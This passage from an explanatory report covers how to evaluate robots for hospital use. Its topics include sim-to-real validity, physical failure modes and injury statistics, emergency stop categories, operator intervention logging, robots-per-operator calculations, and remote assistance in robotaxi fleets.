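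S2R also does not show the direction of the error. It penalises optimistic and pessimistic simulators equally, although an optimistic one is more dangerous for a hospital. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on simulating a surgical robot, reports the average of simulated minus real success rates. Opposite errors cancel in this average too, but its sign shows whether the simulator is too optimistic overall.

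With few trials, chance lowers S2R. If a robot's true success rate is 50% both in simulation and in the real world, and an evaluator runs ten trials in each, S2R will average only about 0.82. A developer could also raise S2R without improving the robot, by adjusting the domain randomisation ranges until the simulated success rate matched the real one.

### Which claims simulation can support

Simulation is good for choosing between policies if its rankings have been checked on similar tasks and robots. A developer can then use it to discard weak policies before running weeks of real trials. Measures computed from recorded data, without running the robot, may not work as a substitute. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) computed 67 such measures, and none tracked how often the robot picked up an object, probably because grasps fail at first contact, which a recording cannot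 reproduce.

Simulation is also good for finding hazards. The Gemini Robotics team edited dangerous objects into simulated scenes, found unsafe behaviour and reproduced examples of it on a real robot. One reproduced example is enough to show that a problem exists, but a search that finds nothing may have missed something.

The rate of unsafe behaviour is much harder to predict from simulation than task success is. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies in simulation and on a physical arm, in 12 matched combinations of policy, task and condition with 30 trials each. Task success correlated strongly between the two ($r = 0.91$), but the rate of safety violations, such as knocking over an object while opening a drawer, did not ($r = 0.09$). Part of the mismatch may arise because the scenes matched only approximately, and because operators judged the real trials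 while software judged the simulated ones. Even so, a low violation rate in simulation is weak evidence that the real rate is low.

Simulation alone also can't show that a robot is 99.9% reliable. A developer could run a million simulated trials in a weekend and get an extremely narrow interval, but only for the robot's success rate in the simulator. If that rate is off by 7 percentage points, as in the better cases in *DREAM*, the error is 70 times the 0.1% failure rate the developer is trying to verify, and more simulated trials won't reduce it.

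## How robots fail physically and why stopping may not be safe

Even a 99.9% success rate doesn't measure how severe the remaining failures are. The robot could put a linen bag on the wrong shelf or break a nurse's wrist.

### Eight kinds of failure

Physical failures fall roughly into eight kinds, though one accident often involves several. Perception errors, lost communications and harmful instructions have close counterparts in software.

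A perception error occurs when a machine responds wrongly to what its sensors detect. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes a death in which an unintentionally tripped light sensor led a robotic platform to strike a worker. A program that misreads a scanned invoice makes a similar mistake, but the immediate result is a wrong number rather than an injury.

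Lost communications matter most when a person is steering the robot remotely. If the linen robot is moving at 1 metre per second and the network drops for half a second, it travels half a metre without guidance unless something on board stops it. By contrast, a software-only program that loses its connection can usually wait and resend the request.

A robot can also carry out a harmful instruction correctly, just as a script can delete a folder that its user named by mistake. A video that spread in June 2026 shows a Unitree G1 humanoid kicking a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, according to *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (NDTV, 2026). *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy had leaned in during a spinning kick in a martial arts show. Engineers described the robot as functioning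 "as intended", according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026).

Robot hardware can wear out or overheat, as computers can. A motor that holds a load at arm's length draws a current $I$ through windings with resistance $R$ and produces heat at the rate $I^2R$, so doubling the load roughly doubles the current and quadruples the heat. If the controller then limits the current to protect the motor, the arm may sag. An administrator can move a job from an overheating computer to another one, but the robot is still holding the load. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, describes control that copes with hardware faults and falls as an active research topic.

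The other four kinds depend on mass, friction and gravity, so software has nothing much like them.

Grasps slip when friction can't support the load. A gripper that squeezes an object between two fingers, each with force $F$, holds it only if

$$2\mu F \ge m(g + a)$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $m$ the object's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $a$ any upward acceleration. With $\mu$ at 0.5, holding a 2-kilogram bag still takes about 20 newtons per finger. If the arm is lowering the bag at 1 metre per second and stops within a tenth of a second, it takes about 40. An emergency stop can therefore cause the drop.

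In a collision, a moving part hits someone. Lim reports that a G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi in March 2026 swung its arm and injured a child.

A robot can crush or trap a person only if there is a second surface to press them against. In a fatal accident in July 1984, a hydraulic robot pinned a 34-year-old die-cast operator against a "safety pole" (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986, *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*). He had 15 years' experience, and many considered him among the most adept at working with the plant's robots. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which investigated the death, noted that neither he nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised that the back of the moving robot and the fixed pole formed a pinch point (CDC, 1985).

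Loss of balance mainly affects legged robots. At a trade fair in March 2025, Agility's humanoid Digit had been moving boxes competently when it collapsed onto the concrete floor and dropped its load, according to t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*. Agility's senior robot safety engineer told a conference in Seoul that a robot that balances dynamically is bound to fall, and that the aim is to protect people when it does, ZDNet Korea reports.

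### Doing harm while finishing the task

A task failure occurs when a robot doesn't achieve the required result. A near miss is an event that could have injured someone but didn't, and an injury is bodily harm. A robot can fail at its task without endangering anyone, for example by dropping a bag in an empty storeroom. It can also complete its task and still cause an injury, for example by bruising a patient on the way to the right shelf.

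An extreme case is the first robot-related death in the United States, which happened on 25 January 1979 at a Ford factory in Michigan where robots picked parts from shelves (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). Layne reports that the arm struck a worker and kept working, and that nobody found him for 30 minutes. Someone monitoring only the number of parts retrieved might not have noticed anything wrong.

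Robots may also harm people without touching them. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study of Amazon's warehouses by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries, such as strains. The robots took over some heavy lifting, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the additional injuries. The comparison draws partly on records from 2016 to 2019 and doesn't prove that any particular robot injured anyone. Still, a test that scores only a robot's deliveries could miss wrist injuries among the people who load it and have to keep up.

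The strict success rate excludes runs with a protective stop but may include runs with a collision. If the linen robot brushes a nurse's arm without triggering a stop and then delivers the bag, the run may count as a success unless the evaluator has listed contact as a reason for failure. Evaluators should therefore record harm separately for every run, including successful ones.

### What injury records count

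No US database covers robot injuries well. Layne, of the CDC's workplace safety research institute, NIOSH, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the matching descriptions. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) used severe-injury reports to the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. OSHA requires employers under its federal jurisdiction to report any work-related amputation, hospital admission or loss of an eye within 24 hours.

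*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims, which also include minor injuries. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015), an article for an industry association, cites a search of OSHA's incident reports.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | Deaths at work in the US | 41 |
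| Anandan | 1984–2013 | Accidents in OSHA incident reports | 37, of which 27 were fatal |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | 2015–2022 | Accidents in severe-injury reports | 77, with 93 injuries |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Compensation claims in Ohio | 1,076, of which one was for a death |

The share of fatal cases ranges from 73% in Anandan's figures to about 0.1% in Ohio. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what each system collects, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the chance that a robot accident will kill someone.

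Even the count of deaths is uncertain. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, but Layne found only 41 in a period two years longer. Layne suspects an undercount because the study includes a death only if its description contains one of the search words and enough detail to confirm that a robot was involved. The CDC's 1985 report called the 1984 death the first documented robot-related fatality in the country, although the Ford worker had died five years earlier.

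None of these studies has a good denominator for calculating a rate, such as the hours people spend near robots. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* cites a 2021 estimate of more than 310,000 industrial robots in US factories. Dividing the nine deaths Layne reports from 2013 to 2017 by that number gives about six deaths per million robots per year. The true rate was probably higher, because fewer robots were in use then. The factory rate is also a poor guide to the risk in a hospital, because a fence separates many factory robots from the people around them.

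Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate injury rates either, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. They suggest better safety standards may have helped, but a change in the number of workers exposed to robots could also have affected the total.

In the OSHA reports, stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. A mobile manipulator has both an arm and a heavy base, so its designers have to prevent both kinds of injury. Switching a robot off doesn't remove every hazard, since people can strain their backs lifting robotic equipment. At least 202 of the Ohio claims involved an unpowered robot.

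### Maintenance and other non-routine work

At least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance. The type of maintenance was described for 17 of them, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance accounted for 42% of deaths in the first half of the period and 73% in the second. Layne thinks better descriptions of the later deaths may explain part of the rise, which would mean the overall figure of 59% is too low.

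A case from OSHA's records shows how a robot's normal operation can become dangerous during a repair. In 2018, a worker entered a robotic cell to adjust a sensor and had an operator restart the robots to check the repair. The worker watched two complete cycles, then stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the robot came down on the worker's head, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*. The description mentions no malfunction in the robot's movement.

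In 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines (The Machine Record, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*). An interlock usually prevents a machine from running while its door is open, but it can't detect whether someone has closed the door from the inside.

The evidence about causes is sometimes weaker. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, describes a lawsuit over a woman's death, which alleges that several safety mechanisms failed. According to the magazine, it is unclear how the robot entered her work area, and colleagues found her only afterwards. The case shouldn't count as proof that the mechanisms failed unless an investigation or a court finds that they did.

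Task benchmarks rarely test how people clear jams, restart robots or change batteries, because scoring stops when the robot finishes or fails. If the gripper jams, the evaluator records a failure, and the work of freeing it isn't scored. Yet a linen robot that makes 40 trips a night makes 14,600 a year. If 1% of those trips end in a fault that needs a person, staff will approach a faulty robot 146 times a year. A deployment case should therefore include tests of these tasks, carried out by the people who will do them.

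### Humanoids so far

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by one of the robots, according to the report in Mint. This is mildly reassuring, but the makers have an interest in the answer, and few humanoids have worked close to people. 610 KONA's *Oregon Company's New Robot Can Work 20 Hours a Day Alongside Humans* reports that Digit's previous model worked more than 65,000 hours. At one of Digit's first sites, walls or laser barriers separated it from the staff, so hours worked under those conditions mostly test the barriers rather than the robot's safety around people.

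The incidents in Xinjiang and Shanxi happened at public performances. NDTV reports that a third robot tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026 and kept throwing kung-fu kicks from the ground as performers backed away.

Workplace databases would miss the two injured children because they weren't workers. News reports fill some of the gap, but they favour filmed incidents and omit how many shows passed safely. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026), NIOSH asked the public eight questions in a November 2026 notice, including which hazards from humanoids matter most to workers. The notice proposes no new rules.

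### Three ways to stop a machine

The usual remedy for all these failures is to stop the robot. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, numbered 0 to 2.

In a category 0 stop, a switch immediately cuts power to the motors. Momentum keeps the joints moving until friction or mechanical brakes stop them. Many industrial arms have brakes that springs hold shut and electricity holds open, so losing power applies them. This stop works even if the software has failed, but the controller can no longer set the arm's path as it slows down.

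In a category 1 stop, the controller first brings the motors to a controlled stop. The safety system then cuts the power, and any mechanical brakes close. This is gentler on the load and keeps the arm nearer its planned path. It depends on the motors and their controls working while the arm slows, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power if braking takes too long.

In a category 2 stop, the controller brakes the robot and then holds it in position with the motors still powered. The robot can resume quickly, but a fault could set it moving again, so someone has to make sure that it stays still.

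### The same stop in four situations

Suppose first that an arm is holding a heavy tray above a table. If the power is cut immediately, spring brakes can hold the arm up, but whether the tray falls depends on the gripper. A spring-closed gripper keeps holding the tray, while a suction cup may lose its grip when the pump stops. Braking before cutting the power avoids the jolt, but a suction cup may still lose its grip once the power is off. Keeping the power on holds both the arm and the tray in place until a motor overheats, the supply fails or somebody removes the tray.

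A mobile base on a ramp needs a brake that works without electricity. If an 80-kilogram robot on a 5-degree slope loses power and has no such brake, it can roll. Over three metres it descends 0.26 metres and, ignoring friction, reaches

$$v = \sqrt{2gh} = \sqrt{2 \times 9.8 \times 0.26} \approx 2.3 \text{ metres per second}$$

which is faster than most people walk. With a spring brake, slowing down under control and then cutting the power is usually best, since a tall robot that brakes abruptly while going downhill may tip over. Holding position with the motors works too, but only as long as the battery and motors do.

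If the robot has already trapped someone, all three kinds of stop can leave that person trapped. Cutting the power locks the brakes with the arm still pressing. Controlled braking may let the arm travel a little further first, which increases the pressure. Holding position can be worst, because the control loop makes the motor push back harder the further someone pushes the arm away.

A person trapped by a robot arm needs it to release the pressure. A controller might reverse the arm along the path it came by, if nobody is behind it. Rescuers might instead release the brakes by hand, but a heavy arm could then drop, so they may have to support it first. Hospitals should practise the rescue on a dummy before they need to free a patient.

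A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Aaron Prather, who chairs a study group on humanoids for the engineering organisation IEEE, told t3n that the red emergency stop button of traditional robotics doesn't really work for humanoids. If someone cuts the power, the robot will probably fall, which can be more dangerous than letting it continue. Braking to a standstill before cutting the power only delays the fall, unless the robot sits or kneels first. The robot can stay upright by holding its position, but this requires constant small movements to balance.

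A fall leaves little time to get away. If a stiff robot has its centre of mass at height $h$ and starts with a small tilt $\theta_0$, the tilt grows at first as

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

With $h$ at 0.9 metres, a 1-degree tilt grows to 45 degrees in roughly 1.4 seconds. A robot whose knees give way could reach the floor sooner. A frail patient can't be expected to step clear in that time.

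Designers therefore have to choose a safe state, a condition that the robot can hold without endangering anyone, and make sure that the robot can reach it. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, suggests in t3n that a humanoid might put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. This takes time and working legs, so it wouldn't help if the robot suddenly lost power. Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Journal that its humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee and, if it can't, collapses onto itself "like an imploding building". That should limit how far the robot falls sideways, although it could still land on someone's foot. International standards for balancing robots are still in preparation.

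### Pausing a software agent

Pausing a digital agent is much easier than pausing a robot because a program needs no physical support while it is paused. The operating system stops giving the program processor time but leaves its data in memory, so it can later continue from the same instruction.

Pausing a software agent can still do damage. If it stops after moving half of a hospital's patient records to a new database, a nurse may find half of them missing until it resumes. Database designers deal with this by grouping changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or leave the data as they were. A robot halfway through lifting a patient can't undo the lift this way, because returning the patient to bed requires another movement that could itself go wrong.

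If a language model directs a robot, pausing only the model may leave the robot carrying out its last command, such as driving forward. The robot's own controller therefore needs a time limit on each command and a safe state to enter when no new command arrives.

### Whether protective stops should count against a robot

A protective stop shows that the robot came close to a hazard and that a safeguard worked. Stops are a useful warning even when all of them have worked, and there is a case for counting them against the robot, because no safeguard works every time. If a safeguard fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, a robot that needs it 1,000 times a year will have about one failure every ten years on average, while a robot that needs it 10,000 times a year will have about one a year.

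The AAI scale subtracts points for both stops and injuries, which treats a stop as a small injury. The second fact is a reason not to do this. Suppose people step into the paths of two robots 100 times each. One robot stops every time. The other stops 70 times, passes too close the other 30 times and touches two people. Anyone who compared only the number of stops would prefer the second robot because it stopped less often.

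A stop should count fully against a robot's productivity because it delays or ends the run, but in the safety record, evaluators should sort stops by cause. If a visitor steps out of a doorway and the robot halts at the proper distance, the stop is mostly a good sign. If the robot chose a path through a group of waiting patients, its planning needs work even though the safeguard caught the mistake. If it stopped for a swinging curtain, nobody was in danger, but enough false alarms could tempt staff to switch the sensor off.

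Evaluators should also record how close the person was and how fast the robot was moving when the stop began, to distinguish ordinary early stops from near misses, in which the robot stopped so late that it avoided a collision only by luck. The most important figure is the share of necessary stops that the robot actually made. The robot's own log can't provide this figure because it won't include a nurse the sensors missed. During the trial, the hospital would need separate cameras or an observer in the corridor to count those cases.

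## Operator intervention and recovery from faults

When a robot drops a bag or gets stuck in a doorway, a person usually has to fix the problem. How often robots need this help determines how many people a hospital must keep on duty. A vendor can make the rate look lower than it is by not counting some kinds of help.

### What belongs in the log

An intervention is any human action that changes or rescues a robot's run. For the linen robot, this includes steering it remotely, choosing a grasp on a screen, clearing a jam, putting the scene back in order and pressing stop. In the invented log below, staff intervened on 12 of the night's 40 trips, once per trip, so the robot made 70% of its trips without help. The last column shows the percentage the hospital would see if the log left out one kind of help.

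| Intervention | Number | Trips "without help" if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | 2 | 75% |
| Choosing a grasp on screen | 5 | 82.5% |
| Clearing a jam | 1 | 72.5% |
| Resetting the scene, such as restacking fallen bags | 3 | 77.5% |
| Pressing stop | 1 | 72.5% |

A vendor that counted only remote driving would report 95%.

Resets are probably the easiest to miss, because a nurse who straightens a pile of bags may not think of this as operating a robot. Chojecki lists hidden human help among the threats to a valid autonomy score, and asks for complete logs, replays and random audits. Software can record remote help automatically. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that the driverless-truck company Aurora starts recording as soon as a remote specialist opens the assistance software, and links the session to that person. Such a system would not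 record a visitor moving a trolley out of the robot's way, so whoever watches the corridor for missed stops during the trial should note this help too.

Each entry should give the time, the kind of help, how long it took (including the walk to the robot), who noticed the problem and how the run ended. Approvals need their own column, because an operator who approves a plan unchanged has spent time on the run without altering or rescuing it.

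Requests for help also need a column. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey in a letter that its driverless cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a remote agent answers. Those requests didn't change the car's behaviour, but an agent may already have started reading them.

### Cycles and hours instead of actions

The AAI autonomy axis counts uninterrupted actions. For a software agent, an action is usually a call to a tool, such as opening a file, and the agent's log lists every call. A robot has no equally obvious unit. A ten-minute trip to deliver linen could count as one delivery, perhaps a dozen movements, or 30,000 motor commands at 50 a second. If an evaluator sets the cap at 50 actions and counts motor commands, the robot reaches the maximum after one second.

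Task cycles and hours mean the same thing for any robot doing the same job. The linen robot needed 12 interventions in 40 trips, or one every 3.3 trips. Over an eight-hour night, that is one every 40 minutes. The hospital needs the hourly rate to plan its staffing, but a robot that spends half the night at its charger would look better than it should if judged by hours alone. Evaluators should therefore count only working hours and report the cycles as well.

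### Interruptions of software agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

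More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Interruptions can therefore become more frequent as autonomy increases. The same could happen on the ward if the remote operator stopped approving each grasp and started watching for mistakes.

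Supervising by interrupting suits software because most mistakes can be corrected later. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and Claude labeled only 0.8% irreversible, though Anthropic couldn't inspect the data by hand. But a robot operator who relies on interrupting has to see the problem before the arm touches anyone.

The reasons for interrupting also differ. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because they had already received enough help to continue alone in 7%. The second reason will rarely apply to a robot delivering linen, since few people will want to finish the delivery themselves.

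### Recovery and strict success

A robot that clears its own faults needs less help. Suppose a fraction $f$ of attempts runs into a recoverable fault, such as a slipped grasp, and the robot clears a share $RA$ of these faults without a person. The share of attempts left with an uncleared fault is $f(1-RA)$, so the strict success rate is

$$S = 1 - f(1 - RA)$$

This assumes that attempts without a fault succeed, that no attempt has more than one fault, and that a cleared fault doesn't spoil the result or trigger a safety stop.

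If a robot has faults on 10% of attempts and clears none of them, its strict success rate is 90%. If it clears 70% of them, the rate is 97%. To reach 99.9%, it would have to clear 99% of them, so the developer might do better to prevent some faults.

How often a robot succeeds depends on its fault rate as well as its recovery rate. A robot that barely passes the AAI-4 gate, with a recovery rate ($RA$) of 0.90, succeeds on 99% of attempts if faults affect 10% of them, but on only 95% if faults affect half.

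A developer can also raise $RA$ by classing difficult faults as unrecoverable, which removes them from the calculation. Those faults still make an attempt fail, so if they occurred in a further fraction $g$ of attempts, $S$ would fall by $g$. Chojecki asks evaluators to publish the number of faults and the recovery rate for each type, which would reveal this reclassification.

Trials also contain far fewer faults than runs. In 200 runs with a 10% fault rate, the robot faces about 20 faults. If it recovers from 14 of 20, the measured recovery rate is 70%, but the 95% Wilson interval is 48% to 85%. The true rate could be too low for AAI-2 or more than high enough for AAI-3.

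### How many robots one person can serve

Suppose each attempt takes a robot $c$ minutes and each uncleared fault takes an operator $h$ minutes to fix, during which the robot does no other work. On average, the robot works for $c/[f(1-RA)]$ minutes between calls for help. One operator working without a break can therefore serve at most

$$N = 1 + \frac{c}{f(1-RA)\,h}$$

robots. With a one-minute cycle, a 10% fault rate and three minutes of help per fault, the robot works for ten minutes between calls and $N$ is 4.3, or about four robots. If the robot clears 70% of its faults in negligible time, it works for 33 minutes between calls and the limit rises to about twelve.

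Research on human-robot interaction has its own terms for these quantities. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of that field, describes neglect tolerance as the time a person can leave a robot alone, and treats it as a practical measure of a mobile robot's autonomy. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can handle:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

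With ten minutes of neglect time and three of interaction, this gives the same 4.3.

*Autonomy* also reports Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's argument that levels of autonomy are most useful when applied to each subtask, because a level for the whole job is an average. Neglect time also varies by subtask. An operator might safely ignore the linen robot for an hour while it drives along corridors but only for a few minutes while it picks up bags. If all five robots reach the storeroom together, they may all need attention within minutes, which an average neglect time would not show.

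The limits of four and twelve assume that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with another. In practice, some faults overlap, so robots have to queue. The table uses a standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer, in which the times between faults and the repair times vary randomly.

| | Clears no faults | Clears 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on robots per operator | 4 | 12 |
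| Average wait for help at that limit | 2.8 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Most robots with an average wait under one minute | 2 | 4 |

A hospital that wanted help to arrive within a minute on average could thus give each operator only two robots without recovery or four with it, so recovery doubles the number but no longer triples it.

The model also treats faults as independent, which they often aren't. If a network fault stops all twelve robots at once and each takes three minutes to fix, the last one waits 33 minutes for help. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco similarly left clusters of Waymo's cars motionless at intersections. Thubron, in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, reports that the blackout caused a spike in requests that overwhelmed the remote-assistance system. Average demand would have been a poor guide to the number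 of agents Waymo needed that day.

### Work completed for a given amount of help

Some buyers will accept a robot that needs help several times a night, while others want no calls for help. They could compare robots using Chojecki's delegability frontier, which plots the best achievable quality against the amount of help permitted. In this example of 40 trips a night, quality is the share of trips that end in a delivery, with or without help, and each intervention saves one trip that would otherwise have failed.

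| Average interventions allowed per night | Clears no faults | Clears 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The two robots look equally good with four interventions a night but perform quite differently without any, so a demonstration with an engineer standing by to help would hide the difference.

Chojecki also reduces the curve to a single number, the fraction of autonomy demands at which the robot still reaches a target quality. If the target is 99% and the scale starts at ten interventions a night, the robot without recovery scores 0.64 and the robot with recovery scores 0.92. If the scale starts at four interventions a night, the same robots score 0.10 and 0.80. Because the scores depend on where the scale starts, a buyer should ask for the curve itself.

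The budget is an average, so a robot could meet it with no interventions on most nights and 30 on a single night. Counting interventions also gives a five-second click the same weight as a twenty-minute rescue, although Chojecki's definition lets evaluators count the cost of help instead. Staffing depends more on the minutes of help and the worst nights than on the average count.

### Remote help in use

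Warehouse picking suits remote help because a person can often fix a failed grasp with one click. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company whose remote staff do this work, has advertised as many as 50 robots per person. If an arm picks an item every six seconds and each fix takes the operator ten seconds, the fan-out formula gives 50 robots per person only if each arm needs help on no more than about one pick in 80. The advertised figure is a vendor's maximum, and queues for help would reduce the number one person could handle.

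Home humanoids need much more help with unfamiliar chores. When 1X began taking orders for its Neo humanoid in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could steer the robot through chores it hadn't learned. An operator who is steering a robot can handle only that one, so the fan-out (the number of robots per operator) is one.

Driverless-car companies publish more numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), the Chinese company WeRide reported 40 vehicles per operator for 2025, up from ten a year earlier, although it has only three in Saudi Arabia. Its competitor Pony AI has 20 per operator.

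These ratios are weak evidence of how often the cars need help. A fan-out of 43 could describe a car that needs 14 seconds of help every ten minutes or one that needs 20 minutes of help every 14 hours. All seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose the frequency of help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Waymo's figures give a rough upper limit on the time remote agents spend per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of agent time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests but excluding help from people who go to the car.

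The type of help also differs. Interiano says that Aurora's specialists can only give information or advice, which the truck acts on only if it can do so safely. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's letter describes a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. An intervention log that didn't separate advice from remote driving would make these systems hard to compare.

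### Delay and lost connections

Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay than remote advice is. The senator's office found one-way delays from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Motional's video and sensor data took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator, and instructions took 80 to reach the vehicle. With the same delays, a linen robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 0.38 metres. If the operator took another second to react, it would travel nearly 1.4 metres before the correction began, which is too far in a crowded corridor.

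May Mobility's delay was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but could reach 500. A remotely driven robot needs a speed limit based on the worst delay, because a limit based on the average would be too high when the network slows down.

Operators can give advice over a slower connection as long as the robot checks it against the current scene. Waymo says that an agent's response arrives within seconds of the request, including thinking time, and that the car keeps driving itself meanwhile. Its software can reject the advice, and the other companies gave similar assurances.

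The senator's office is sceptical because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the incident. It shows that human help can introduce an error, though one case doesn't show how often such checks fail. The log should therefore record operators' mistakes as well as the robot's.

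If nobody answers, the robot has to handle the situation itself. Interiano says that Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without an answer, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo's cars are supposed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. The senator's office objects that this assumes the car can get there without the advice it has just asked for. The cars stuck at San Francisco's intersections suggest that the objection has some merit. A linen robot that stops in front of a fire door would cause a similar problem.

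### Attention and takeover time

An operator who has just freed one robot needs time, beyond any network delay, to work out where the next one is, what it is holding and who is nearby. If this adds 30 seconds to the three minutes of help, the limits of four and twelve robots fall to three and ten, before accounting for queueing.

Operators also get tired. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night, and must leave their workstations during breaks. Tesla told Senator Markey that its operators typically spend 7.5 hours at their screens, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, and that its software checks for inattention. These are the companies' own accounts, and none shows how well an operator performs in the eleventh hour of a night shift. A hospital could find out by sending operators simulated faults at different times of night and recording how long they take to respond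 correctly.

Waymo's agents answer a car's request for help, usually within seconds, and then return to a shared pool. They don't have to watch the cars continuously, which is hard when almost nothing happens, and a small team can serve a large fleet. But this works only if the car detects when it needs help.

### Recognising when to ask

A robot can ask for help it doesn't need or fail to ask when it does. Suppose five linen robots together make 200 trips a night, and six of those trips (3%) end in a fault that the robot can't clear. If the robots detect 80% of these faults and also send a false request on 2% of the other trips, the operator receives about nine requests a night, nearly half of them unnecessary. More than one fault a night still goes unreported. If the robots asked for help more readily, they would report more faults but also lengthen the operator's queue.

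Waymo's cars send requests for help in ambiguous situations even when they can proceed confidently, but these false requests cause relatively little disruption because the cars keep driving while they wait. A linen robot that stood in a doorway until someone answered would block the doorway with every false request.

Software agents offer some evidence that models can recognise difficult situations. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Noticing that a bag has slipped out of a robot's gripper also differs from asking about an ambiguous request, because it depends on sensors as well as judgement.

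To find cases where the robot should have asked for help but didn't, an evaluator needs to review a random sample of runs without a help request, including runs that the robot recorded as successful.

### Temporary help or permanent safeguard

Companies that see remote help as temporary can point to WeRide, whose ratio rose from 10 vehicles per operator to 40 in one year. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, and it expects this to continue and staffing to be adjusted accordingly. A higher ratio also lowers costs, so these companies have a reason to raise it whether or not the cars have improved, and they can do so by letting passengers wait longer for help.

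Tesla, by contrast, calls remote support an industry-wide safeguard rather than a crutch, Thubron reports. Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, expects people to have a role in safety "for the foreseeable future" because even advanced AI can't predict every situation on the road, according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. It surely can't predict every situation in a hospital either.

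Both views could be right, since faults can become rarer without disappearing. But the remaining faults will tend to be unusual, and operators will have had less practice at handling faults. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a 1983 essay on industrial automation. If a ward's robot needs someone to intervene only twice a year, the person on duty may never have done it before, so the hospital will have to train staff for it.

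Whether the hospital can eventually do without the operator depends on what would happen if a request for help went unanswered for ten minutes. If the robot can wait safely and the only consequence is late linen, the operator is there for productivity, and the hospital can reduce the operator's hours as the robot improves. If a patient could get hurt, the operator is part of the safety system, and a low number of requests does not justify removing them.

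## Whether the robot is viable in production

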